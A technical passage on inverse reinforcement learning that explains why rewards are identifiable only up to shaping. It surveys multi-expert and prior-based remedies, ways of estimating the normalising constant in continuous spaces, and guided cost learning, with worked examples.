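Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the ambiguity theorem to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for fixed-length episodes and bounded rewards. Two rewards produce the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes to state–action pairs that the expert visits with probability zero. These pairs include all those in states that the robot can never reach from its starting positions, so a learned reward can take any bounded value there without affecting the fit.

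Restricting the reward to a simple formula doesn't necessarily help. Cao and colleagues work through a case familiar to control engineers: a one-dimensional state, linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, and a quadratic reward with six coefficients. The expert's policy is a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the state, so three numbers describe it completely. That leaves three numbers in the reward undetermined. One is a harmless constant, but the other two matter.

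Take the dynamics s′ = s + a + noise, with a discount of 0.9, and an expert whose action has mean −s/2 and variance 1. The task might be keeping a cart near the middle of a track. Cao and colleagues' formula allows all of these rewards, among others:

- −0.153s² − 0.25a²
- −0.5(a + 0.5s)²
- −2.75sa − 1.625a²

An engineer would read the first reward as the textbook objective of staying near the middle without using too much force. The second is the log-probability reward without its constant. The third rewards pushing towards the middle and has no penalty for distance from it.

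If the motor loses half its strength, so that s′ = s + 0.5a + noise, the three rewards lead to different controllers. The first reward now gives a mean action of −0.56s, which partly compensates for the weaker motor. The second still gives −0.50s, and the third gives −0.41s. If the first reward is the true one, a learner that inferred the third weakens its action when it should strengthen it.

### What a second expert adds

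The ambiguity arises because Q combines immediate reward with the value of what comes later. Observing the same reward under a different trade-off between the two can separate them. Suppose two experts have the same reward but different discounts or dynamics. The formula applies to both, with unknown value functions v₁ and v₂:

log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

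This gives one linear equation for each state and action, nk in total, with 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough for the equations to determine either value function up to a constant, the equations also determine the reward up to a constant. The theorem requires that the experts share exactly the same reward and that the observer know both discounts, both sets of dynamics and the weight on entropy.

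For the rover, either an expert with a different discount or an expert driving with crossed wires would meet the condition. The expert with crossed wires would still spend 80% of its time in the Sun, whereas the log-probability reward predicts 20% and the tilted reward predicts almost none. In the linear-quadratic problem, two experts with different discounts always determine the quadratic reward up to a constant.

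Cao and colleagues also tested this numerically on a problem with 10 states, five actions, and randomly generated reward and dynamics. They gave the algorithm the exact dynamics and the exact optimal policy for a discount of 0.95, then ran it from six random starting points. The learned rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly, with errors on the order of 0.0001, but did not match the true reward. Sampling error could not explain the mismatch because the inputs were exact. When they added a second policy, optimal for a discount of 0.25, the algorithm consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

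Discounts of 0.95 and 0.25 are far apart. If the environments are very similar, the equations may still have a unique solution in principle, but small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the system. They leave out the smallest because adding a constant to the reward never has any effect. Whether two environments differ enough is therefore a matter of degree, and a pair of experts can satisfy the theorem's condition but still be useless with realistic data.

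Two environments can also look quite different and still fail the test. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition for failure simply: the reward is unidentifiable if shaping it one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same altered reward. A cart on a rail, with position x and speed u, is a simple example. In each time step of length h, the simulator moves the cart to x + hu and then changes its speed according to the motor's push. One expert drives a cart with a weak motor and the other a cart with a strong one. For any function w of position, the shaping term

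w(x) − γw(x + hu)

is identical for both, because neither motor affects the next position. The two experts together therefore still leave a whole function undetermined. It would do no harm on a cart with a third motor, but it could if someone put the cart on a moving belt.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends Cao and colleagues' analysis of two experts to larger groups. Each additional expert adds n unknown values and nk equations, so the ratio of equations to unknowns rises quickly. But the added equations help only if they are independent, and demonstrations from ten carts with ten different motors would still give no information about w.

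A single expert can sometimes act, in effect, like several experts with different horizons. Kim and colleagues (2021), whose result Cao and colleagues restate and extend, considered deterministic environments with a fixed number of steps and a reward that doesn't change over time. With one step left, the odds between actions depend only on the immediate reward. With two steps left, the expert also weighs one step of future reward.

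In the rover's last step, an expert with the true reward would press each button half the time, because the reward depends only on where the step begins. An expert with the log-probability reward would still press one button four times as often as the other. Two steps are enough to recover the rover's reward up to a constant.

This works in general only if the expert can reach every state in the same number of steps. If the states form two groups and every move goes from one group to the other, adding c to every reward in the first group and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the second does not change the behaviour, because the discounted changes cancel in pairs.

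In the deterministic case, it is enough that the starting state can reach every other state and lies on two loops whose lengths have no common factor greater than 1. In a three-state example by Cao and colleagues, with loops of two and three steps, observing seven steps is enough. They extend the theorem to random dynamics, provided that the actions are at least as varied as the possible next states.

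The usual benchmarks don't supply this kind of data. None of the 17 numbers in Walker's state is the time remaining, so an expert network whose only input is the state can't behave differently as the episode runs out. Experimenters could train experts with different discounts or motor strengths. With human demonstrators, they could change the environment, for example by adding weight to a tool, but they couldn't set a person's discount. They would also have to assume that the person's goal stayed the same.

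### Features, networks and priors

Early IRL methods limited the ambiguity by limiting the rewards they considered. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed the reward was a linear combination of known features. The 22 road features in Ziebart and colleagues' taxi study, for example, could not express most shaping functions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state that, with linear rewards, a change in the weights leaves behaviour unchanged only if the corresponding change in reward is shaping, apart from differences in places the expert never visits. With a few well-chosen features, there may be no such change.

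But the guarantee holds only if the features are right. Suppose one designer gives the rover a single feature, being in the Sun. The fitted weight is 1.54, which is correct. Another designer chooses two features, pressing Hold in the Shade and pressing Hold in the Sun. Weights of −0.73 and 0.73 then reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly. Both designers have an exact fit and no remaining ambiguity, but the second has the wrong reward. They can't determine from the data who chose the right features, because each set contains a reward that reproduces all of the expert's behaviour.

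Replacing the features with a large neural network brings the ambiguity back, because the network can approximate almost any function of state and action, including the true reward plus almost any shaping term. In 2017, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli avoided hand-made features with a method that doesn't require a reward class. It constructs the rewards for which, to first order, no small change to the expert's policy improves the return. Because the data leave many such rewards, the method then picks one by a second-order criterion.

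Regularisation or a prior will select one of the rewards compatible with the demonstrations, but not necessarily the expert's. If two rewards make the demonstrations equally likely, Bayes' rule implies that the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities, however many demonstrations there are. More demonstrations therefore can't correct a prior that favours the wrong one.

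The rover gives a simple test. Here are the rewards that three reasonable rules choose from those compatible with the expert, and how much time a new learner spends in the Sun after the wires cross:

| Rule | Hold in Shade | Go in Shade | Hold in Sun | Go in Sun | Time in Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | −0.73 | 0.04 | 0.73 | −0.04 | 46% |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | −0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 48% |
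| Hold always pays zero | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 | Almost none |
| *True reward* | *0* | *0* | *1.54* | *1.54* | *80%* |

The first two rules are the standard penalties in machine learning, and the third fixes the reward of one reference action. None of them recovers the true reward. Choosing the reward with the most zeros doesn't identify it either, because the true reward and the rewards chosen by the second and third rules each have two zeros. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses sparsity and low rank as priors, which makes sense when there is independent reason to believe the expert's reward is sparse or low-rank. The rover's true reward has a simple structure, since it depends only on the state, and requiring that would have recovered it up to a constant.

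Researchers who state their choice of normalisation openly tend to claim less for the reward they recover. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) first fits the expert's policy, then solves for the one reward that satisfies a chosen normalisation. According to the paper, any policy that gives every action some probability has a maximum entropy explanation. The normalised reward therefore exists even if the expert did not follow the maximum entropy model, but it need not be the expert's reward. If the expert did follow the model, the two rewards match only if the expert's reward also satisfies the normalisation.

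If the only plan is to train a policy in the original environment, this ambiguity matters little. Regularisation is then a good way to choose among the compatible rewards, and one could pick whichever makes training fastest.

### Learning the whole set

Some theorists avoid choosing a single reward by estimating the set of all feasible rewards, which are those under which the expert is optimal. The formula at the start of this section turns each choice of V and A into a reward, so estimating the set means estimating the formula's unknown parts: the dynamics and the set of actions the expert takes in each state.

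Most of the theory concerns finite environments. Zhao and colleagues credit Metelli and others with the first results, in 2021, on how many samples inverse reinforcement learning needs. Those results assumed a simulator that the learner could query at any state and action. Zhao and colleagues replaced the simulator with recorded data. Their algorithm uses pessimism, which means it keeps its reward estimates low where data are scarce. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the size of the environment and also depends on how well the data cover the states visited by the policy used for evaluation. Their lower bounds show that no algorithm could do much better.

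Researchers even disagree about how to measure success. Zhao and colleagues constructed pairs of problems that are at distance 0 under an earlier metric by Lindner and others, but whose corresponding sets of rewards are at distance 1 under their own metric.

In these results, the number of episodes is polynomial in the size of the environment, which includes the number of states. Walker has 10¹⁷ grid cells, so any such bound is useless for it. According to Zhao and colleagues, Dexter and others (2021) analysed continuous states directly, but with a simulator to query and a discrete set of actions, whereas Walker's torques are continuous.

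The set always contains the zero reward, under which every policy in every environment is equally good. So the set on its own gives no reason to prefer any policy after the dynamics change. Acting on it still requires choosing one member or weighting the members, which brings back the problem of the prior. Zhao and colleagues prove guarantees for transfer, but only when the new environment is sufficiently similar to the old one.

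### How much data the identifiable part needs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyze the error from having finitely many demonstrations when rewards are linear in d known features. They assume that no combination of the features is a pure shaping term, so the best weights are unique. With n expert trajectories, the squared error in the weights then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. If the dynamics are deterministic and the model of the expert is correct, the squared error is roughly d/n, and no algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

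The result holds in continuous spaces and depends on the number of features rather than states. It does not need the uniform coverage of states that the same authors' 2024 analysis of reward transfer required to recover the weights. Behaviour cloning achieves the same rate when a simple d-dimensional formula describes the expert's policy, so IRL has a statistical advantage only when the reward is simpler than the policy.

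Random dynamics also make maximum likelihood, which would use the data most efficiently, a non-convex problem, so an optimiser may get stuck at a poor solution. The minimax version of maximum entropy IRL stays convex but may need more data. Whether any algorithm can be efficient in both data and computation is an open question, even for small finite environments. The extension from linear rewards to richer classes such as neural networks is also an open question.

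The error measure in these bounds weights each direction in the space of rewards by how much a change in that direction alters the expert's behaviour. Shaping directions have zero weight, so no amount of data can determine them. Some other directions have tiny but nonzero weights. If a feature matters only during falls, and one trajectory in a million includes a fall, its weight is about a millionth of the weight of a feature that matters in every trajectory. Estimating its reward to the same accuracy would take about a million times as many demonstrations.

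## Computing the normalising constant in continuous spaces

To find the part of the reward that demonstrations determine, an algorithm using the maximum entropy model has to compare the expert's trajectories with all the others the expert could have produced. The normalising constant Z sums over all of these trajectories. A computer can calculate Z exactly for a small grid but not for a robot arm with continuous torques, so practical methods estimate it from a limited set of trajectories. Two rewards that differ only on trajectories outside that set then get the same score.

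### Exact sums, from a grid to Google Maps

Take a 10 × 10 grid with four moves from each square and plans of 50 moves. There are 4⁵⁰ plans, or about 10³⁰, but nobody has to list them. Write Z_t(s) for the sum of the exponentiated returns of all plans of t moves starting from square s. Then Z₀(s) = 1 and

Z_t(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) Z_{t−1}(s′)

Huge numbers of plans pass through the same square with the same number of moves left. This recursion, a form of dynamic programming, sums over their remaining moves only once. Fifty rounds of 400 multiplications give the exact Z for every starting square.

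The recursion needs a table entry for every state and a sum over every action. An arm with seven joints has a state of 14 numbers, an angle and a velocity for each joint. At ten values per number, the table has 10¹⁴ entries. Ten levels for each joint's torque give 10⁷ actions per entry, so one round of the recursion takes 10²¹ multiplications. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, tried a grid on simulated arms that move in a plane. The grid was intractable for arms with more than two links, that is, with more than four numbers in the state.

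Dynamic programming can work even with a very large number of states. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) fitted rewards on a road network with 200 million states, using 110 million recorded trips. Each state is a road segment and each action is a turn onto another segment. Dynamic programming is feasible here because there are typically fewer than ten turns to choose from and a given turn always leads to the same place, although Barnes and colleagues still had to split the network into regions and compress it. Training the final reward, which has 360 million parameters, took 1.4 years of GPU time.

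The baseline was predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for manoeuvres such as U-turns. Its best route matched the driver's exactly on 42.8% of car trips worldwide, compared with 49.6% for the learned reward. Barnes and colleagues report relative improvements of 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers, which they tested in fewer cities.

Even this exact sum can diverge. A route may circle a block any number of times, so Z has infinitely many terms. Z is finite only if the weight of long routes shrinks faster than their number grows. Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the training loss when rewards came close to zero. They controlled the problem by carefully choosing initial values, learning rates and stopping rules.

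An exact Z also doesn't guarantee that the reward describes what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. A version of the model with a separate parameter for each segment learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. Drivers presumably don't prefer gated roads, but the reward corrected the route by compensating for the wrong feature in the map data.

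### A quadratic approximation around each demonstration

The normalising constant has an exact formula when the return is a quadratic function of the actions with a single peak, because exp(R) then has the shape of a Gaussian. Levine and Koltun applied this formula to other returns using the *Laplace approximation*, which approximates the return near each demonstration with a quadratic.

With deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state, the actions determine the whole trajectory. Write u for the vector of all the actions in a demonstration, d numbers in total. Let g be the gradient of the return with respect to those actions and H the matrix of second derivatives. For another action vector ũ,

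R(ũ) ≈ R(u) + (ũ − u)ᵀg + ½(ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u)

Putting this into the integral for Z gives

log p(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

The return at the demonstration, R(u), cancels out, leaving the slope and curvature of the return there. Near a peak H is negative definite, so the first term is zero if the demonstration lies exactly on the peak and negative otherwise. The second term is larger for a sharper peak. The best reward therefore puts a sharp peak in the return at each demonstration.

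For a movement of 100 steps with seven torques, d is 700 and H is a 700 × 700 matrix, which an ordinary computer handles easily. Levine and Koltun also derived a faster version that linearises the dynamics. Its computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the movement. Neither version requires solving a reinforcement learning problem each time the reward changes.

In their arm experiments, the true reward had a peak in the middle of the workspace, surrounded by four pits, and a penalty on squared torque. The algorithm received a grid of 25 bump-shaped features and the squared torque. To score a learned reward, they computed globally optimal paths under it from 32 new starting states and compared the true returns of these paths with the best possible. As they added links to the arm, the computing time grew moderately and the quality of the learned reward hardly declined.

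This is good evidence for recovery, because the test used new starting states and a search of the whole space for the best path under the learned reward. The result also depended on the 26 features, which could express the true reward. Each bump's weight applied across the whole bump, including places the demonstrations never reached. When Levine and Koltun supplied only the position of the arm's tip on a two-link arm, the linear version failed, but a more flexible version that models the reward as a Gaussian process succeeded.

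The Laplace approximation ignores the return far from the demonstration. Suppose the return has two peaks of equal width, one at the demonstration and one elsewhere that is higher by 5. The exact model puts only 0.7% of the probability around the demonstration, so the demonstration would be strong evidence against this reward. The Laplace approximation gives the demonstration the same likelihood as if the second peak didn't exist. A learner trained from scratch on this reward could then settle on the second peak, as it would in the Ditch under the patchy reward.

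Ignoring the second peak is sometimes right, because demonstrations may be only *locally optimal*, meaning that no small change to the actions would improve the return. For example, a skilled driver may take every bend perfectly on a route that is longer than necessary. The exact model assumes the driver considered the shorter route and mostly rejected it, so it lowers that route's reward. The Laplace approximation assumes only local optimality. In a navigation task with locally optimal demonstrations, the grid-based method did not converge to the correct policy however many demonstrations it received, while both versions of Levine and Koltun's method did.

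The drawback is that a globally optimal expert provides no more information than a locally optimal one. The method also needs smooth features and deterministic dynamics.

### Samples from a fixed distribution

Another approach is to estimate Z from random trajectories. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) starts from a baseline policy and looks for the trajectory distribution closest to the baseline's that roughly matches the expert's feature totals. The result is the maximum entropy formula with each trajectory's weight multiplied by its probability under the baseline.

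The algorithm draws N trajectories τ₁, …, τ_N from some sampling policy, once, and uses them throughout. It estimates the model's average of any feature f as

Σᵢ wᵢ f(τᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(R(τᵢ)) × U(τᵢ) / π(τᵢ)

U(τᵢ) is the probability of the trajectory's actions under the baseline, and π(τᵢ) is their probability under the sampling policy. This reweighting is called *importance sampling*. The transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, so the algorithm needs no model of the dynamics.

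Boularias and colleagues learned a reward similar to the expert's from ten demonstrations and only ten random trajectories, on a 50 × 50 grid where moves failed 30% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL with a learned model of the dynamics did much worse and failed to recover the high reward at the goal.

They then applied the method to ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. The states and actions are continuous. They recorded 17 human movements, used 10 as demonstrations, and fitted 290 weights. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, policies trained on the learned reward caught the ball every time.

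We can learn little from this about the player's true reward, which nobody knew. The experimenters scored the policies by whether they caught the ball, and "the ball is in the cup" was one of the features. A global search was also infeasible, so they started the policy search from slightly altered versions of the other seven human movements. An error in the reward for a very different swing would therefore probably not have affected the result.

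Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues developed path integral IRL for robot arms in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013). The method samples smooth variations of each demonstration, then fits weights that make the demonstration more probable than its variations. Like the Laplace approximation, it assumes only that each demonstration is locally optimal. The Autonomous Motion Department's *inverse optimal control* page lists two uses: choosing among the many joint positions that put a hand in the same place, and planning movements for grasping. *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning* (2016) uses the method to predict how people reach when working side by side. *Planning on the fast lane* (2020) estimates Z for a car from sampled driving policies.

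### Why fixed samples fail in many dimensions

Importance sampling works badly when the samples come from a distribution unlike the one the reward implies, and small mismatches multiply with each dimension. For example, the current reward might imply a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, while the samples come from a normal distribution with the same centre but 1.5 times as wide. In practice, nobody would know the target distribution this well in advance.

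Let w be the ratio of the target density to the sampling density. A common measure of efficiency is the *effective share* of samples, 1/E[w²]. If it is 10%, then 1,000 samples are worth about 100 drawn from the target itself. For one dimension and a sampling distribution σ times as wide as the target,

E[w²] = σ² / √(2σ² − 1)

At σ = 1.5, this is 2.25/√3.5, or about 1.203. The dimensions are independent, so their factors multiply and the effective share is 1.203⁻ᵈ.

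| Dimensions | Effective share of samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 100 | About one in a hundred million |
| 700 | About one in 10⁵⁶ |

The last row is the arm moving for 100 steps with seven torques. The shares fall so fast because, in a high-dimensional space, the samples and the target's probability lie at different distances from the centre. In 100 dimensions, nearly all of the target's probability lies about 10 units from the centre, but nearly all the samples fall about 15 units from it.

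Sampling closer to the demonstrations is risky. If the sampling distribution is less than about 0.71 times as wide as the target, E[w²] is infinite, because the rare samples in the target's outer regions get enormous weights. Reducing the number of dimensions helps much more. If five numbers describe the motion of each joint, the arm's movement has 35 dimensions and the effective share is about one in 640. This is one reason to sample smooth trajectories, but doing so leaves jerky ones out of the comparison.

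In 700 dimensions, an estimate of log Z from 1,000 samples would typically be too low by about 90. This error matters because its size depends on where each reward is high. The algorithm lowers the reward only along the sampled trajectories, so if the reward is a neural network and is far too high in a region that no sample reaches, the algorithm does not lower it there.

Small samples cause a further problem when the reward has many weights. With 290 weights and fewer than 290 samples, some choice of weights almost always scores the average demonstration above every sample. Multiplying those weights by ten makes the gap ten times larger, so the estimated likelihood can rise without limit. The methods of Boularias and Kalakrishnan both penalise large weights, which can stop this growth but adds no information about unsampled trajectories.

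Work on human movement has run into the same difficulty. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, note that researchers studying human motor control want to know the cost function itself. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that sampled trajectories often lie close to the observed ones and may explore too little of the space.

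*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) adds new trajectories as the cost changes and adjusts how much they count. In a comparison with path integral IRL, which started from 20 noisy variations of the optimal trajectory, the new method's final trajectory had a true cost closer to the optimum. Guided cost learning took a related approach in 2016, retraining the sampling distribution as the cost changed.

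Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the minimal-observation method to people reaching in a plane. They used seven candidate cost terms with weights that vary over time. One cost function, dominated by joint acceleration, predicted the movements of different people in different postures with high accuracy. They take this as support for a single principle behind such movements, but other combinations of the seven terms might predict them about as well, and no true cost is available to check against.

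### Matching over short horizons

Since the problem grows with the number of action dimensions, one can compare shorter pieces of behaviour. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) does this for costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. At each point in a task, the algorithm samples many action sequences of K steps, weights them by exponentiated negative cost, and compares the states they reach with the next K steps of the demonstrations. It then updates the cost, carries out the first action of the weighted average sequence, and repeats from the new state, centring the next samples on the rest of that sequence.

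Hopper has three torques and episodes of 1,000 steps, so a full trajectory has 3,000 action dimensions. With K = 20 steps, each comparison involves only 60. The method needs a simulator that can be reset to any state along a trajectory. It also assumes that the cost is a function of the state plus a quadratic penalty on the actions. Walker's standard reward has this form, so it is a favourable benchmark for the method.

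Xu, Gao and Hsu prove that small mismatches over K steps add up at most linearly over the task. If every K-step mismatch, measured as a KL divergence, is below ε, then the distribution of visited states differs from the expert's by less than T√(ε/2) over T steps. This difference cannot exceed 1, so for a 1,000-step task the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.000002. The bound also covers only behaviour, not how far the learned reward is from the true one.

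In their Hopper experiment, the return with K = 5 rose quickly but levelled off at about 1,100, a third of the expert's. With K = 20, it passed 3,000 in under a million simulator steps. K = 100 gave nearly the same final return but took over ten million steps.

In a more demanding test, the cost was learned without noise and then used to optimise a new policy with heavy random noise added to the actions. The table gives returns as a share of the expert's return without noise. The f-IRL method matches the distribution of states the expert visits.

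| Task | Expert, under heavy noise | Receding horizon IRL, new policy | f-IRL, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Hopper | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Ant | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Much of the apparent loss occurs because the noise makes the task harder. On Walker, the new policy earned about 95% of what the expert earned under the same noise. On Hopper it earned about 75%, so some of the loss there may come from the learned cost. Without noise, the two IRL methods were almost equal on Hopper, Walker and Ant, and the difference on Walker appeared only when the dynamics changed.

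Noise is a limited change, however. Xu, Gao and Hsu warn that local optimisation may tie the learned cost to the optimiser that produced it, but they leave tests with different optimisers to future work. A cost fitted with 20 steps of lookahead must still explain actions the expert takes for benefits at step 200. It can do this by assigning a lower cost to states that lead to those benefits. An optimiser that looks further ahead would then count the benefits twice.

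Barnes and colleagues shortened a different part of the computation. Their method considers all possible routes for the first ten steps, then follows the single best route to the destination, so distant rewards still count. It trained 70% faster than ordinary maximum entropy IRL and gave the most accurate routes, but it beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers, and the threshold for statistical significance was a lenient p < 0.122. They suggest that drivers may also choose routes this way, considering the alternatives nearby and approximating the rest.

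### Why a shorter horizon can fit better

A short horizon might be expected to save computation at the expense of quality. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that it can improve quality too. They studied finite environments in which the expert uses a discount γ₀ and the algorithm uses a discount γ that may be smaller, so that it looks less far ahead. With N demonstrated state–action pairs, they bound the loss in true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

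(2R_max / (1 − γ)²) √(log(|S||Π_γ| / 2δ) / 2N) + R_max(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| the number of states, and |Π_γ| the number of policies that could be optimal at discount γ. The first term is the error from learning the reward from few demonstrations, which grows with γ. The second is the error from using a shorter horizon than the expert's, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The best γ can therefore be lower than the true one, especially when data are scarce.

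The bound explains the direction of the effect better than its size. At γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90 R_max, while the largest possible loss is 100 R_max. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu also argue that |Π_γ| grows with γ, starting from a single policy at γ = 0. That argument seems to fail when rewards can depend on the action, because any deterministic policy is optimal at γ = 0 under a reward of 1 for its own actions and 0 for all others. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² grows with γ regardless, so the bound still contains two opposing errors.

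The experimenters tested two IRL methods, maximum entropy and a linear programming version of Ng and Russell's, on four kinds of grid task with a true discount of 0.99. They scored each learned policy by the number of states in which its action differed from the expert's. The best discount was below 0.99 for every task and every amount of data. They could also find a good discount without knowing the true one, by holding back 20% of the demonstrations and choosing the discount that predicted them best.

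These scores measure how well a policy imitates the expert when it uses both the learned reward and the learned discount factor. They do not show that the learned reward is closer to the true one, and there is reason to doubt that it is. With plentiful data, the linear programming method made few errors even at very small discount factors, because it could match the expert's action in each state, much as behaviour cloning does.

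In the solar-powered rover example, a reward of 1.39 for pressing Go in the Shade, −1.39 for pressing Go in the Sun and 0 for pressing Hold reproduces the expert perfectly at a discount of 0. The next state has no influence at that discount, so after the wires cross a learner would press the same buttons and spend only 20% of its time in the Sun. Even with the original wiring, a maximum entropy learner trained on this reward at the expert's own discount of 0.9 spends 53% of its time in the Sun, compared with the expert's 80%.

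## Guided cost learning and its locally valid costs

A fixed set of samples gives a poor estimate of the normalising constant in high dimensions, so the sampling distribution has to move towards the trajectories that contribute most to that constant under the current reward. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) trained a controller on the cost while still learning that cost, and used the controller's trajectories as samples. To their knowledge, no earlier method had combined unknown dynamics, a high-dimensional system and a neural network cost that reads the raw state. A real robot learned to put a plate in a rack and pour almonds into a cup, but the cost it learned for pouring was much less useful for training another controller.

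### The loop

Finn and colleagues work with costs, so the maximum entropy model becomes p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z, and a low cost c means a high reward. With N demonstrations and M sampled trajectories, they minimise

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ c(τᵢ) + log [(1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)]

The first sum runs over demonstrations and the second over samples, and q(τ) is the sampler's density at τ. The second term estimates log Z. A gradient step lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of each sample in proportion to its importance weight, exp(−c(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ).

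The best q for estimating Z is proportional to exp(−c). This is also the distribution that a maximum entropy learner with cost c produces, so training a controller on the current cost gives better samples for the next cost update. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with a controller that either moves at random or roughly tracks the average demonstration.
2. Run it a few times (five in the simulations) and add the trajectories to those from earlier rounds.
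3. Update the cost network by gradient steps on L, using random batches of demonstrations and samples.
4. Improve the controller by one step on the new cost, and go back to step 2.

Step 4 uses an earlier method by Levine and Abbeel. It fits a linear model of the dynamics at each time step to the latest trajectories, computes the best controller for those models, and limits how much the controller can change from the previous one. This limit keeps the controller where the linear models are roughly accurate and prevents it from optimising too heavily for a poor early cost. The controller minimises expected cost minus entropy, so it keeps some variety in its movements rather than always producing the lowest-cost one.

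Earlier methods solved a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate cost. In guided cost learning, the controller never has to be optimal for the current cost, because importance weights correct for the difference between the controller's trajectory distribution and the one the cost implies. Gleave and Toyer note that a few reinforcement learning steps after each cost update can be enough. The samples come from many successive controllers, so the denominator of each weight is the sample's average density under all of them.

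The correction works only if the mismatch is small. The robot arm has seven torques and moves for 100 steps, which gives the same 700 dimensions as the earlier case, where samples spread 1.5 times too widely were almost all worthless. By the same formula, the effective share is 87% for a sampler that is 1% too wide, 5% for one that is 5% too wide, and about one in 45,000 for one that is 10% too wide. Adapting the sampler therefore helps greatly, but with around 100 trajectories per task, the estimate of Z was probably still rough.

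Like the simple formula it is based on, the objective also assumes deterministic dynamics. This is probably a minor source of error for a robot arm whose movements have little randomness.

### Why the demonstrations join the samples

Step 3 also adds each batch of demonstrations to the samples used to estimate Z. Finn and colleagues found this necessary with small batches. Without it, the objective can become unbounded, and in practice it often did.

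A batch with one demonstration D and one sample S shows why. If only S is used to estimate Z, then

L = c(D) − c(S) + constant

The network can lower L forever by making D cheaper or S more expensive. This is the runaway growth that penalties on large weights had to stop in the older sampling methods. If D is also used to estimate Z, and both trajectories have the same density, which we can set to 1, then

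L = log ½[1 + exp(−(c(S) − c(D)))]

L is now 0 when the costs are equal, −0.686 when the cost of S is 5 higher, and never lower than −0.693. Widening the gap from 5 to 500 lowers L by less than 0.01, so the runaway stops. The same holds in the general case, because lowering a demonstration's cost now also raises the estimate of Z.

In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) restate the algorithm as the training of a classifier and give a second reason for adding the demonstrations to the samples. The estimate of Z has a very high variance if the sampler misses low-cost trajectories, and training gives the demonstrations a low cost by design. Adding them guarantees that the samples include at least those trajectories.

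Weighting a demonstration requires the density with which the demonstrator would have produced it, which is unknown. Finn and colleagues instead fit a single Gaussian to the demonstrations and use its density. The estimate of Z then covers the neighbourhood of the demonstrations and whatever the controllers have tried, but a region of low cost that neither has reached still contributes nothing to it.

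### The cost network and its regularisers

The cost has the form

c(x, u) = ‖A y(x) + b‖² + w‖u‖²

where x is the state, u the torques and y(x) a set of features computed by a neural network. The algorithm learns A, b and the network, but the weight w on torque is fixed in advance. So it does not learn how the expert trades effort against progress, which is part of what one might want to know about an expert's objective.

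For the hardest simulated task, the cost has about 16,000 parameters. The 20 demonstrations contain 100 steps each, or 2,000 states in total. Finn and colleagues start the network as the identity function, which favours simple costs, and add two penalties. The first is

Σₜ [(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]²

It applies to demonstrations and samples alike, and is zero when the cost changes by the same amount at every step. Sudden jumps are often a sign of overfitting, and a smoother cost is easier for a new controller to optimise. The second penalty applies only to demonstrations:

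Σₜ [max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)]²

The penalty is meant to make the cost fall steadily as the expert gets closer to finishing. As printed, though, the formula penalises only rises of more than 1 per step, which is less strict than the paper's description.

Both penalties suit tasks where the goal is to reach a target, but they would suit Walker badly. A steady gait returns to nearly the same pose with every stride, so a cost that depends on the pose can't keep falling. Gleave and Toyer describe the architecture and the regularisers as tricks needed to make the method work, and as particularly well suited to the goal-reaching tasks in the paper.

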